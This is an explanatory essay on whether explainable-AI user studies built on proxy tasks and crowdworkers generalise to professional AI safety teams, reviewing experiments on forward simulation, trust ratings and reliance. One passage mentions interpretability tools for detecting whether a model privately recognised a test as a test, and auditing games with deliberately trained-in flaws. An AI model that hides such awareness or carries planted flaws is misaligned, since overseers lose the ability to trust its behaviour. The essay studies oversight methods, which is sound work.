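# External validity of explainable AI user studies: what proxy tasks and crowdworkers can tell us about professional safety teams

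## What the studies test and what it takes to carry a result over

Researchers in explainable AI (XAI), a field of computer science, develop methods for showing people why an AI system gave a certain output or what goes on inside it. These methods are needed because most modern AI systems learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by engineers. When such a system flags a scan as cancerous or turns down a loan, neither its users nor its makers can simply look up the reason.

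Explanation methods differ in what they show people. A feature attribution scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. For images, the usual form is a saliency map. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes the simplest way to make one, which is to compute how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each pixel and then draw the most influential pixels brightest. An example-based explanation shows other cases instead. A system that classifies a skin lesion as malignant might display the most similar lesions from its training data, with their diagnoses. Other tools examine the model's internals. For instance, researchers can train a sparse autoencoder on the numbers that a language model computes as it processes text. The autoencoder re-expresses those numbers as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time,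 and a person labels each feature by looking at the passages that activate it.

Looking at an explanation isn't enough to tell whether it is good. Chaszczewicz recounts tests from 2018 in which Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of image classifiers, or trained them on random labels, and then drew saliency maps. Only two of the methods fully passed. The others gave maps that looked very similar whether or not the model had learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld later pointed out that such a failure may be specific to a particular combination of method and task, but even then a convincing map is weak evidence on its own.

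In user studies, researchers measure people's behaviour or opinions as they use an AI system and its explanations. The participants are often workers whom the researchers recruit and pay online. The results are difficult to apply to other settings, such as the work of a safety team, the professionals who examine an AI model for dangerous flaws and advise on whether and how to deploy it.

### Three levels of evaluation

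In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) sorted tests of explanations by how much of the real situation each test keeps.

In an application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do the intended task. For example, if the explanations are meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors use them to diagnose that disease, and the researchers count errors caught or new facts found. Doshi-Velez and Kim also count studies in which experts do a shortened or partial version of their task as application-grounded. They recommend comparing the method's explanations with those a human colleague would give, which is a tougher baseline than no explanation.

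In a human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task, and the participants can usually be lay people. They may pick the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict what the AI will output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they work out what change to the input would make the AI give a different answer. These proxy tasks stand in for the work that the explanation is meant to support.

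A functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher chooses a formal proxy for explanation quality, such as how few features a model uses, and shows that a new method scores better on it.

Doshi-Velez and Kim accepted the two cheaper levels, partly for practical reasons. Experts are expensive and hard to recruit, while lay participants cost less and are available in larger numbers. Even experiments with lay people take time and need ethical approval, which is hard to justify for a method that is still immature, and some experiments on people would be unethical. They also had a scientific reason. To find out which kinds of explanation people grasp under severe time pressure, a researcher needs to hold the task's complexity fixed, which is possible with an abstract task but not on a hospital ward.

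Doshi-Velez and Kim attached a condition to each concession. They considered a formal stand-in most appropriate once experiments with people have validated it, and they said a simplified task should "maintain the essence of the target application". They listed the question of which factors make up that essence among the open problems. To answer it, they proposed a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns, and each method's measured performance on each task in the cells. Patterns in the table would show which tasks have similar needs. They conceded that filling it would be expensive, because every cell requires a test in a real application. In the meantime, they offered the rule that the claim should match the evaluation, so a researcher who claims to help with a particular application should test in that application or on a closely related task.

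### External validity and its neighbours

The general theory of such inferences is older than XAI. In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, a standard textbook of research design, Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) define external validity as whether a causal relationship holds across different people, settings, treatments and outcomes. The treatment is what the experimenters vary, which in an XAI study is the explanation or the tool.

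In their example, an experiment shows that a preschool programme raised the later reading scores of poor African American children in Memphis in the 1980s. The question is whether a partly similar programme starting tomorrow would raise the mathematics scores of poor Hispanic children in Dallas. Nearly everything has changed, but the second case is no broader than the first. The inference from crowdworkers to a safety team is also from one particular case to another. A bigger sample of crowdworkers would make the original result more precise, but it wouldn't make the study any more similar to the safety team's situation.

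External validity is easy to confuse with two other kinds of validity. In a hypothetical study, 200 crowdworkers judge loan applications with an AI's advice, and researchers randomly assign half of them to also see a feature attribution. This half agrees with the AI more often, and the researchers conclude that explanations increase trust.

- Internal validity concerns whether the attribution caused the difference in this experiment. If the participants who found the attribution confusing gave up halfway, those who remained may have been more agreeable to begin with.
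- Construct validity concerns whether the things in the experiment deserve their names. Agreement with the AI may reflect trust. It may equally reflect boredom.
- External validity concerns whether the attribution would have the same effect on loan officers in a bank.

External validity matters only if a study is internally valid, because generalising an unsound causal inference cannot produce a sound one (*Validity in Music Information Research Experiments*, 2023). *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for experiments on people who use AI, holds that strength in any kind of validity it lists cannot make up for weakness in another. For example, a perfectly randomised study with a badly chosen measure will still answer the wrong question.

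Shadish and colleagues explain that a real effect may not carry over to a new setting because its cause works only under certain conditions. A lit match starts a forest fire only if there are dry leaves, oxygen and no rain, and people forget to mention conditions they are used to. They give the example of Endostatin, a drug that shrank tumours in a Boston laboratory in the 1990s. Other respected researchers could not reproduce the effect, even with drugs shipped from Boston, until scientists travelled there to learn how to store and handle the drug, and where and at what angle to inject it. The original team had not known which of these details mattered. An AI's explanation probably depends on conditions too. It helps someone catch the AI's mistake if they have time to read it and know enough to notice what is odd, and if the mistake shows up in the explanation. An experimenter can supply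 all of these conditions without noticing.

### Three claims of increasing ambition

How much of this matters depends on what a reader wants to conclude from the study. The weakest claim is that an effect can occur, meaning that some people caught more errors because of an explanation. A stronger claim is that the effect goes in a particular direction, or that one tool is better than another. The strongest is that the effect has a particular size.

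Methodologists in other fields make similar distinctions. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) describes a framework by Egami and Hartman that treats generalizing the sign of an effect and generalizing the effect itself as separate problems with separate estimators. *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies* (2026) treats a ranking of alternatives as a result in its own right. Its method requires experimenters to declare which factors may vary, and limits any claim of generality to the range from which they drew those factors.

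A little arithmetic shows why each claim needs a closer match than the one before. Suppose that cases come in several kinds, that kind *k* makes up a share *w*ₖ of the total, and that the explanation changes people's accuracy by *d*ₖ on cases of that kind. The average effect is then

*D* = Σ *w*ₖ*d*ₖ.

With the same people and the same tool, an explanation can raise accuracy in the laboratory and lower it at work simply because the AI is wrong less often at work. In a hypothetical example, the explanation raises accuracy by 10 percentage points on cases where the AI is wrong and lowers it by 2 points on cases where the AI is right, because people start to doubt good advice. In the laboratory, the researchers have arranged for the AI to be wrong 30% of the time, so the average effect is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = +1.6 points. At work, the AI is wrong 5% of the time, so the average effect is 0.05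 × 10 − 0.95 × 2 = −1.4 points.

The claim that explanations can help people catch errors still holds, since it needs only one kind of case with a positive effect. The claim about direction no longer holds. It would have if the explanation had helped on both kinds of case, say by 10 points and by 2, because then no mix could make the average negative. Even then, the change in mix would have reduced the average benefit from 4.4 points to 2.4. To predict the size, a reader needs the effect on every kind of case to carry over and the mix to match.

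The same logic applies to rankings, because the difference between two tools is itself an effect with a sign. A ranking can carry over to a new setting even when the effect sizes don't. For example, if the new setting halves the benefit of both tools, the better one is still better. But a ranking doesn't show whether either tool is better than no tool, which is often what a team with a limited budget wants to know.

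Evidence from the social and behavioural sciences suggests that effect sizes are unreliable even when the setting stays the same. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites Aczel and colleagues, who report that when independent analysts reworked the data of published studies, 74% of the reanalyses reached the same qualitative conclusion as the original, but only 34% closely matched its numerical estimate. When other teams collected new data on the same question, the effects were typically less than half as large as first reported. This evidence is not specific to XAI, but if effect sizes usually do not hold up when the same question is studied again, there is less reason to expect them to hold for a different profession.

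### Mook's defence of artificial experiments

Despite these limits, studies that use lay people and toy tasks can be useful. *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983), by the psychologist Douglas Mook, gives the classic explanation. Critics were dismissing laboratory experiments for their biased samples and artificial settings. Mook answered that many experimenters never meant to generalise to the world outside. They had a theory that predicted what should happen in the laboratory, and they checked whether it did. An artificial finding can also be worth having because it shows what can occur, even if it rarely does.

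An XAI experiment can test a theory about people even when its task doesn't resemble a safety team's work. Suppose a theorist holds that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and hardly weigh its content. If so, a placebo explanation, one that is random or irrelevant, should raise agreement with the AI about as much as a real one. An experimenter can test this with crowdworkers who sort imaginary mushrooms, because the theory is about people and the prediction is about the experiment. Nobody could run the test in a working hospital, where worthless explanations would endanger patients.

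Mook also argued that artificiality sometimes makes a result more convincing, because a phenomenon that appears under conditions that ought to prevent it must be fairly powerful. The same reasoning applies to failures. If people with unlimited time cannot predict the output of a model that uses only two features, there is little reason to expect them to predict the output of a model with billions of parameters on a deadline.

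The most useful reply accepts his argument but examines how far it applies. *On effects that do occur versus effects that can be made to* (2023) grants that research on both kinds of effect advances knowledge, but criticises social psychology for concentrating almost entirely on the second kind. In its main example, an experiment by Song and Schwarz, participants rated five invented food additives with hard-to-pronounce names as more harmful than five with easy names, as the theory had predicted. Bahník and Vranka later got the same result with the same ten names, but the effect disappeared when they used 50 new names from a standardised procedure. It also failed to appear for the names of criminals, Syrian cities and Turkish beach resorts. The first experiment had established an effect of ten particular names, so even a claim about what can occur may hold more narrowly than its wording suggests.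 An XAI experiment built on one dataset and a dozen hand-picked cases runs the same risk.

Mook's defence holds for studies that test a mechanism, and a reader shouldn't mark one down for using a task about mushrooms. But a safety team deciding whether to buy a tool or train its staff on one has a different question. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) reports a similar distinction in economics, Schram's suggestion that internal validity may come first for researchers who test theories, while external validity matters more to those who look for empirical regularities. Problems arise when readers treat a study designed to test a theory as evidence of an empirical regularity.

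There are legitimate ways to carry a result over to a new setting. Shadish and colleagues note that scientists generalise constantly and almost never by drawing random samples of people, tools and settings. On their account, scientists compare the study with the target on visible features and work out which differences don't matter. They also look for differences that would make the effect disappear. They estimate values between those they tested or, at much greater risk, beyond them. And they try to explain why the effect occurs, so that they can tell whether its causes are present elsewhere. This last practice gives Mook's experiments their practical value. If placebo explanations work because people lack the time to read them, a reader of the study can find out whether the safety team has time.

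A study's visible resemblance to the workplace, however, is easy to overrate. *External validity is more than skin deep* (1982), a defence of laboratory research on aggression, argues that external validity depends on the meaning participants give to the situation and to their own actions. So a bare web page that participants treat as work may be a better stand-in for the workplace than an office mock-up with real software that they treat as a game.

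### The target, and the order of the checks

*Against external validity* (Reiss, 2018) argues that framing the problem this way encourages poor reasoning about the target. The objection has some force, because a reader who starts from a study and asks how far its results extend is liable to overlook whatever the study left out. It is safer to start by describing the people for whom the conclusion has to hold.

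A safety team examines a whole model over days or weeks. Its members divide up the search, choose among several tools and argue about what they find. They are looking for a flaw that may not exist and whose form they cannot specify in advance. Doshi-Velez and Kim give safety as a case for explanations because nobody can list all the scenarios in which a complex system may fail. The team therefore needs what they call global understanding, of general patterns in the model's behaviour, as well as local understanding of why it gave a particular output. The team then advises on whether and how to deploy the model, and often never learns whether its advice was right, because a missed flaw can stay hidden for a long time.

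With that profile, a reader can first state the study's result in one sentence, much as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends. The sentence covers who took part, what they did, which AI help they had, what changed and by how much, compared with what, and over what period. The reader can then compare each of these details with the team.

The task is the first thing to compare between a study and a safety team's work, because if participants did a different kind of work, a close match on everything else won't make the inference sound. The outcome measure, which determines what "better" meant in the study, comes second. The participants and what they knew come third, followed by their working conditions, such as the mix of cases, the time available and whether they could consult colleagues. The stakes come last because a laboratory can seldom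 reproduce them, so most studies will fall short there however well they match on the rest. The tool belongs in every one of these comparisons, because a feature attribution that helps a person judge one loan application may do little for a team searching an entire model.

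## Checking the task: predicting the AI versus making the decision

Forward simulation, the proxy task of predicting the AI's output, is popular with researchers because every prediction is either right or wrong. At work, people usually already have the AI's output and must make their own decision. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) used the same photographs and the same two kinds of explanation in both a prediction task and a decision task. Participants predicting the AI's output favoured one kind of explanation, while those making the decision favoured the other.

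### The fat-content experiments

The participants were US adults on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. They looked at 24 photographs of plates of food, each with a yes-or-no question about whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. A simulated AI answered the same questions. The researchers deliberately made it wrong on six of the 24 plates, so it was right 75% of the time.

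Each participant saw 12 plates with each of two kinds of AI explanation. The example-based kind, which Buçinca and colleagues call "inductive", showed four other plates that the AI considered similar and left the participant to work out what they implied. The "deductive" kind listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised. Errors could show up in either kind. For example, one deductive explanation listed avocados and bacon for a plate of apples and beets.

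In the proxy task, participants saw the photograph, the explanation and the plate's true fat content, and answered the question "What will the AI decide?" The analysis covers 183 of them. A separate group did the decision task, in which they gave their own answer about the food and could use or ignore any help from the AI. Of the 102 people in that analysis, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with explanations, 19 saw the recommendation alone and 18 had no AI.

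| | Proxy task: examples | Proxy task: ingredients | Decision task: examples | Decision task: ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust rating (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Participants who preferred this AI | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Correct answers when the AI was right | not reported | not reported | 78% | 81% |
| Correct answers when the AI erred | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

Participants answer correctly in the proxy task by predicting the AI's output, and in the decision task by judging the food correctly. The gaps in trust are small, at 0.15 and 0.24 points on a five-point scale, but both are statistically significant and they run in opposite directions. A designer relying on these ratings would have chosen examples after the proxy task but ingredients after the decision task.

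In the decision task, people trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients, but they caught more of its errors when it showed examples (63% against 48%). The proxy task's ratings happened to favour examples, so they matched error detection better than the ratings of the people making the decisions. This is stronger evidence against relying on ratings than against using proxy tasks.

Even the advantage of examples depends on how often the AI is wrong. If we take the figures at face value, examples gain 15 points on the AI's errors and lose 3 on its correct answers, so they come out ahead only if the AI errs more than about one time in six. (The 3-point loss was not statistically significant, so the true threshold may be lower or not exist at all.)

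### Forced and optional attention

Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to mental effort, which people tend to avoid when they can. Participants have to study the explanation to do the proxy task as intended, but in the decision task they can glance at it and accept the AI's recommendation.

On this account, proxy-task participants had to work through both kinds of explanation and so preferred the easier one. They did rate the ingredient lists as more mentally demanding. Decision-makers could skip that effort and may have taken a list of ingredients as a sign that the AI was competent, which would explain both their higher trust and their failure to notice errors. The researchers suspect this but did not measure how closely anyone read the explanations.

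A third study offers some indirect support. In it, 11 people, mostly graduate students, did the decision task in person while thinking aloud. Eight preferred examples, nine said they trusted them more and ten found them easier to understand, much like the participants in the proxy task. If the decision task itself produced the preference for ingredients, these participants should have shared it. Having to talk about the explanations probably made them pay attention to the explanations.

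The comparison is loose because eleven graduate students in a laboratory differ from crowdworkers in other ways too. Many of them said errors were easier to spot with examples but agreed with the AI's errors more often when it showed examples, which is the opposite of the online result. Still, the study casts some doubt on the idea that the realistic condition is one where people can choose whether to pay attention. Members of a safety team have to write up their findings and defend them to colleagues, so in that respect they may be more like someone thinking aloud than a crowdworker clicking through pictures of food.

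### The study by its own standard

Buçinca and colleagues call their decision task the "actual" task and class it as application-grounded because a nutrition aid is meant for the general public. Crowdworkers are therefore plausible users, but none of them was choosing a meal or managing a diet, and a wrong answer had no consequences for them. Without the AI, participants were right 46% of the time on a yes-or-no question, which is no better than chance, so they had little knowledge of their own with which to judge the AI's advice. The experiments therefore compare two artificial tasks, one of which gives people more freedom to ignore the explanation.

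The two experiments differed in more than the participant's goal. Only the proxy group knew the true fat content. In the decision task, the explanations included the AI's recommendation, the trust question came every four plates instead of every twelve, and the pay was $5 instead of $2. Any of these might have affected the ratings. Because separate people did each task, the experiments also can't show that any individual would change their mind. Buçinca and colleagues report, in a single sentence, that they repeated both experiments with an almost identical setup and got the same main results. This makes a fluke less likely, but the tasks still differed in the same ways, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

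Opinions of the two explanations reversed, but their performance ranking did not. The explanations tied on the proxy task, at 64% correct predictions. A researcher who looked only at that accuracy would have concluded that the choice of explanation made no difference, and would have missed the gap in error-catching, which is a serious omission.

Even the tie is hard to interpret. Participants knew the true fat content, and the AI was right on 75% of the plates. Someone who ignored every explanation and always predicted that the AI would be right would have scored 75%, 11 points more than the participants did. No group did the proxy task without explanations, so we can't tell whether either kind helped. The experiment shows how a proxy task can go wrong, but the researchers might have learned more from a better-designed forward simulation.

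### When the same people do both tasks

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) avoided the problem of separate samples in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They recruited 1,250 Mechanical Turk workers to estimate the prices of New York apartments, most of them with the help of a model that multiplied each feature by a weight and added up the results. The versions of the model differed in whether they used two features or eight and whether participants could see the weights, but all gave the same predictions. For each apartment, participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

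As expected, people predicted the model best when it had two features and visible weights, but this didn't improve their own estimates. On ordinary apartments, they followed that model no more closely than the others, although following it would have helped because its estimates were more accurate than theirs. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. Participants who could see the weights corrected the model less on these apartments than those who couldn't. Better forward simulation therefore didn't lead to better decisions by the same people, as shown by their behaviour as well as their opinions.

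The result also suggests that optional attention isn't the whole explanation, because these participants had just been forced to think about the display to predict the model's output. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the visible weights overloaded people, who then overlooked what was odd about the apartment. When they added a note about the unusual combination of rooms in a later experiment, the disadvantage of visible weights essentially disappeared. In another experiment, participants made an estimate before they saw the model, and those with visible weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments.

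To catch a mistake, a person has to examine the case as well as the model, but forward simulation rewards only attention to the model. An analyst on a safety team who is absorbed in a detailed display of a model's internals may overlook something strange in its output, though an experiment with lay people and eight features can only suggest this.

### The case for forward simulation

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter? (2026)*, a preregistered experiment that used forward simulation as its main measure, acknowledges that results on proxy tasks may not carry over to the performance of people and AI together. It still treats the ability to predict the AI as a "minimal requirement", reasoning that if an explanation can't help people predict the AI in a controlled setting, where they have no domain knowledge or visual intuition to rely on, it is unlikely to improve their decisions in practice.

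This is reasonable for explanations meant to teach people how an AI works, but less convincing for those meant to expose a mistake. A person who reads "bacon" beside a photograph of apples and beets can reject the AI's answer without being able to predict what it will say about the next plate.

People who use an AI for advice need to know when it is likely to be wrong. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out that forward simulation doesn't measure whether an explanation conveys this uncertainty. They suggest asking participants to judge, from the explanation, whether a prediction is uncertain. This task is still simple enough for lay people, but it resembles what users need to do.

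The case for forward simulation is stronger for safety teams, because part of their work is prediction. A team may have seen a model refuse a dangerous request in testing and want to know whether it will also refuse when someone words the request differently, or when the model can use other software. The team has to predict how the model will behave on untested inputs, which is much closer to forward simulation than to judging a plate of food.

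Some safety researchers use the term "proxy task" for tests of this sort. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's research on the internals of models, Neel Nanda describes grounding the work in proxy tasks that address safety problems in current models. He uses the term for any testable stand-in for such a problem, so evidence against testing people by having them guess an AI's verdict on fat content doesn't automatically count against the tasks he describes.

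### Predicting what a changed input will do

A variant of forward simulation comes closer still to this kind of safety work. The predictor sees how a model responded to one input and predicts its response to an altered version. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally (2026)* sets out the procedure formally. A model *M* receives an input *x* and gives the answer *y*. The researchers change the question to produce a new input *x′*, and a predictor *P* tries to guess *M*(*x′*), first without an explanation *e* of the original answer and then with it. The benefit of the explanation is the improvement in accuracy:

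benefit = accuracy of *P*(*x*, *y*, *e*, *x′*) − accuracy of *P*(*x*, *y*, *x′*).

The second term is the baseline missing from the fat-content proxy task. The predictor can be a person or another AI, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior? (2026)* used both.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) reports a large test of this kind in which all the predictors were AI agents. The researchers built a pipeline that looks for unexpected behaviour in a language model, edits the prompt and measures whether the behaviour changes. For example, Google's Gemma model misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the pipeline renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Each test item was a claim that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurred by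 at least 30 percentage points. To keep the answers clear, the researchers used only claims where the measured change was at least 50 points (true) or at most 15 (false).

The main predictor, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, read the original exchange and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions it could also consult one of three tools that read the numbers the target model computes as it processes text: a sparse autoencoder; a natural-language autoencoder, which describes those numbers in words; or an activation oracle, which answers questions about them.

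None of the tools helped the agents tell true claims from false ones. Karvonen and colleagues scored the agents by how often they gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen true claim than to a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, Opus scored 0.814 without tools and between 0.808 and 0.812 with them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also did no better with tools, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse with the natural-language autoencoder, falling from 0.793 to 0.654.

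The experiment contains no direct evidence about people. A person who predicts less well than Opus from the exchange alone has more room to improve, and might benefit from a tool that didn't help Opus. But the failure seems partly due to the tools' outputs. These usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but of the claims where the feature did cause the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder explicitly stated this for only 0.6%. A human reader of the same outputs would also have to guess how the two were connected.

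Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their test is itself a proxy, because anyone with access to the model could make the edit and look at the result. They argue that this is largely unavoidable. Tools for reading a model's internals are most valuable for questions that nobody can check, such as whether a model privately recognised a test as a test. Researchers can only measure how reliable the tools are by trying them on questions of the same form that somebody can check. Failure on those questions is a bad sign for the ones that nobody can check.

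The argument holds only as far as the two kinds of question are alike. The researchers kept behaviours with a clear cause in the prompt, while a dangerous flaw may come from the model's training. The same kinds of tools have helped in auditing games, where researchers deliberately train a flaw into a model.

Unlike a safety team, the predictor is also given the suspected cause. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that this matters much. They took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of an odd behaviour, and gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. In at least 60% of attempts on each case, the published cause was among the model's first three guesses. But someone had already noticed those behaviours. A safety team often has to find the behaviour first, and neither the guessing test nor the main experiment covers that.

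### Screening explanations before a human study

Simulated participants can also help researchers decide which explanations are worth testing on people. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method in which the researcher picks the question the explanation should help answer and generates many cases with known answers. For each type of explanation, the researcher trains a separate machine-learning model on exactly the information a participant would see, then tests it on new cases. If the model trained with one explanation does much better than the model trained with another, the first explanation contains more information about the answer.

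Chen and colleagues compared such models with people on three tasks. The explanations included LIME, which approximates the AI around one case with a simpler model, and SHAP, which divides the AI's output among the input features. Anchors gives a rule that is enough to determine the AI's output in similar cases. A GAM (generalised additive model) adds up a separate contribution from each feature, which people can read directly. The table gives the trained models' accuracy at the largest setting tested.

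| Task | Information shown | Trained model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the AI's output | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | No explanation | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Say whether increasing one feature would raise the output | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Say whether the AI's training data contained a certain error | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
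| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | AI's predictions only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The human results for the first task come from an earlier study by Hase and Bansal. For the other two tasks, Chen and colleagues recruited 20 Mechanical Turk workers per row. Where the trained models' results differed greatly between explanations, people's results did too.

The human results are also better evidence that the task matters than the trust ratings from the fat-content experiments, because they measure accuracy rather than opinion and both differences are statistically significant. People were 28 points more accurate with LIME than with SHAP when they had to reason about a changed feature, but 19 points less accurate when they had to find an error in the training data. However, the groups were small, and the dataset and display changed along with the task.

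A good score for the trained model doesn't mean that people will do well. With LIME, the model was almost perfect at reasoning about a changed feature, while people were right 69% of the time. In pilot studies, people struggled when the data had three or more features, so the final task used two. When the instructions explained the importance scores in more detail, participants mistook the explanation for a strategy and stopped learning from feedback. Screening with a trained model would have revealed neither problem. A low score is more useful, because people are unlikely to find information that a suitable model can't extract after a thousand examples. Chen and colleagues therefore intend the method to inform human studies, not replace them.

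Safety teams have little time, so it makes sense to rule out uninformative tools in advance. But it is difficult to get enough cases with known answers. For the training-data task, each case needed its own AI, with or without the error. Training one takes little compute when the AI predicts incomes from a small table, but a great deal when it is a large language model.

Some researchers skip the training and ask an existing language model to play the participant. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that such a model can score well without using the explanation. They balanced their test so that the AI under study was right on half the cases, which meant that always giving the correct answer would score 50%. On several datasets, language models that saw only a description of the task and the possible answers scored above 70%, so they must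 have been making many of the same mistakes as the AI. Adding explanations changed their predictions very little.

An earlier study had tried to prevent this shortcut by replacing meaningful answers such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0". Poché and colleagues then tested a dummy explanation that only revealed which answer each label stood for, and it beat every real explanation method. They recommend including such a dummy in these tests, along with a larger share of cases where the AI is wrong.

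### Questions to ask about a study's task

- **Could participants have finished the task without using the explanation?** A safety analyst usually can, by running more tests or reading more outputs. If the study took away every alternative, it may show that people can use a tool but not that they would.
- **What would someone have scored by ignoring the explanation?** Look for a group that did the task without one. If there isn't one, work out the score for a simple rule, such as always predicting that the AI is right.
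- **What did participants know when they answered?** Knowing the true answer, or seeing the AI's output, changes what the explanation has to contribute. A safety team usually has the output and often lacks the true answer.
- **Did participants have to find the problem or only judge one that the researchers gave them?** Success at checking a suspected flaw says little about whether the tool would have led anyone to suspect it.
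- **Could someone have settled the question by running the AI?** If so, the study needs a reason to think that the tool would also work on questions that no run can settle.
- **Did people do the task at all?** If an AI took their place, the study measures how much that AI could get out of the explanation, and people still have to be tested.

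## Checking the outcome measure: trust ratings, reliance and what counts as a mistake

The fat-content decision task showed that people can give an AI higher trust ratings when its explanations lead them to catch fewer of its errors. Researchers who measure behaviour instead still have to decide which behaviour counts as a mistake, and following an AI that turns out to be wrong is sometimes the best a participant could have done.

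### Trust as an attitude

*How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) reviews 83 papers on people's trust in AI systems that help them make decisions. Only 22 of the papers defined trust, and between them they used 11 definitions. The review adopts Lee and See's definition, from research on automation, which describes trust as a person's attitude that someone or something will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something.

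Trust is an attitude, so researchers can't infer it from behaviour alone. In an example from Vereschak and colleagues, a seriously ill patient may follow a doctor's advice without trusting it because there is no other treatment, or may trust the advice but not follow it because they can't afford to. An analyst on a safety team might likewise use a tool she distrusts if the team has no other, or not use one she trusts if it takes all day to run.

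The other part of the definition, having something to lose, creates a problem for trust ratings. If the patient's illness is mild and the treatment harmless, the patient loses little by following the advice, even if the doctor is wrong. Vereschak and colleagues would call the patient's attitude confidence, not trust. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) applies the same reasoning to experiments and argues that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor whether the model deserves it.

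Many experiments have this problem to some degree. Twelve studies in the review put nothing at stake for participants. Of the 65 quantitative studies, only 20 used real outcomes, such as a bonus for good performance or a forced wait after each wrong decision. Most used virtual ones, such as game points or a simulated car accident, and these don't always convince people. Participants in one simulated emergency evacuation rated its credibility at 1.5 out of 7.

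Whether these ratings measure trust depends partly on what "trust" means. People can have a sincere opinion about whether a bridge will hold without standing on it, and that opinion may well predict whether they would cross. Similarly, a crowdworker who rates a nutrition AI at 4 out of 5 gives researchers useful information, namely that she expects it to be right. But she might still want a second opinion if she were planning meals for a heart patient. To treat the rating as a measure of trust, researchers have to show that the confidence people report when nothing is at stake predicts how they act when mistakes have consequences.

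### Measuring reliance

Reliance is what people do with the AI's advice. Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting its advice when it is right. Researchers don't use these words consistently. Vereschak and colleagues mostly call following advice "compliance" and asking for it "reliance", though at one point they swap the two definitions. Checking what the researchers counted is safer than going by the label.

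The simplest measure of over-reliance is how often a participant's final answer matches the AI's wrong answer. However, the participant might have given the same wrong answer without any advice. To tell influence from coincidence, some researchers ask for an answer before showing the advice and then let the participant change it. They can then calculate two ratios:

relative AI reliance = (switches to the AI's correct answer) ÷ (cases where the first answer was wrong and the AI was right)

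relative self-reliance = (correct first answers kept) ÷ (cases where the first answer was right and the AI was wrong)

Suppose a participant answers 30 yes-or-no questions in this way.

| First answer | AI's advice | Cases | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 10 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | 6 | 2 |
| Right | Right | 12 | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 0 |

Her relative AI reliance is 6 ÷ 10 = 0.60, and her relative self-reliance is 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33. By switching, she gained six correct answers and lost four, which raised her total from 18 to 20. The AI alone would have scored 22.

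The simple measure makes her look worse. The AI was wrong on eight questions and she ended up with its answer on six of them, which makes her over-reliance 75%. But on two of those six, she had made the same mistake before she saw the advice.

Both ratios are necessary, because someone who always switches to the AI's answer scores a perfect 1.00 on relative AI reliance and zero on relative self-reliance. The number of cases behind each ratio also matters. If this participant had kept one more correct answer, her relative self-reliance would have risen from 0.33 to 0.50. Two people can also have the same ratios while one gains correct answers overall and the other loses them. An expert's first answers are more often right, so she might have only 5 cases in the first row and 12 in the second. With ratios of 0.60 and 0.33, she would gain three correct answers and lose eight.

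Asking participants for their own answer before they see the AI's advice makes a study less like most real uses of AI. Among the studies that Vereschak and colleagues reviewed, 14 asked for a first answer, while 46 showed the advice straight away. All seven papers that tested working prototypes also showed it straight away. The extra step may also make people more critical of the AI, as it seemed to in the apartment-price experiments, so a two-step study may make people look more independent than they would be in a job where they see the AI's output first.

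### How closely ratings track behaviour

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured both ratings and behaviour in the same people. They recruited 208 paid participants through the online platform Prolific to check eight factual claims, including one that a scone can contain a third of a day's recommended calories. An AI system labelled each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. One group also saw a written explanation of the verdict, and another saw a written explanation of the system's certainty. A third group saw only a restatement of the verdict and the percentage. Everyone could open two passages of evidence.

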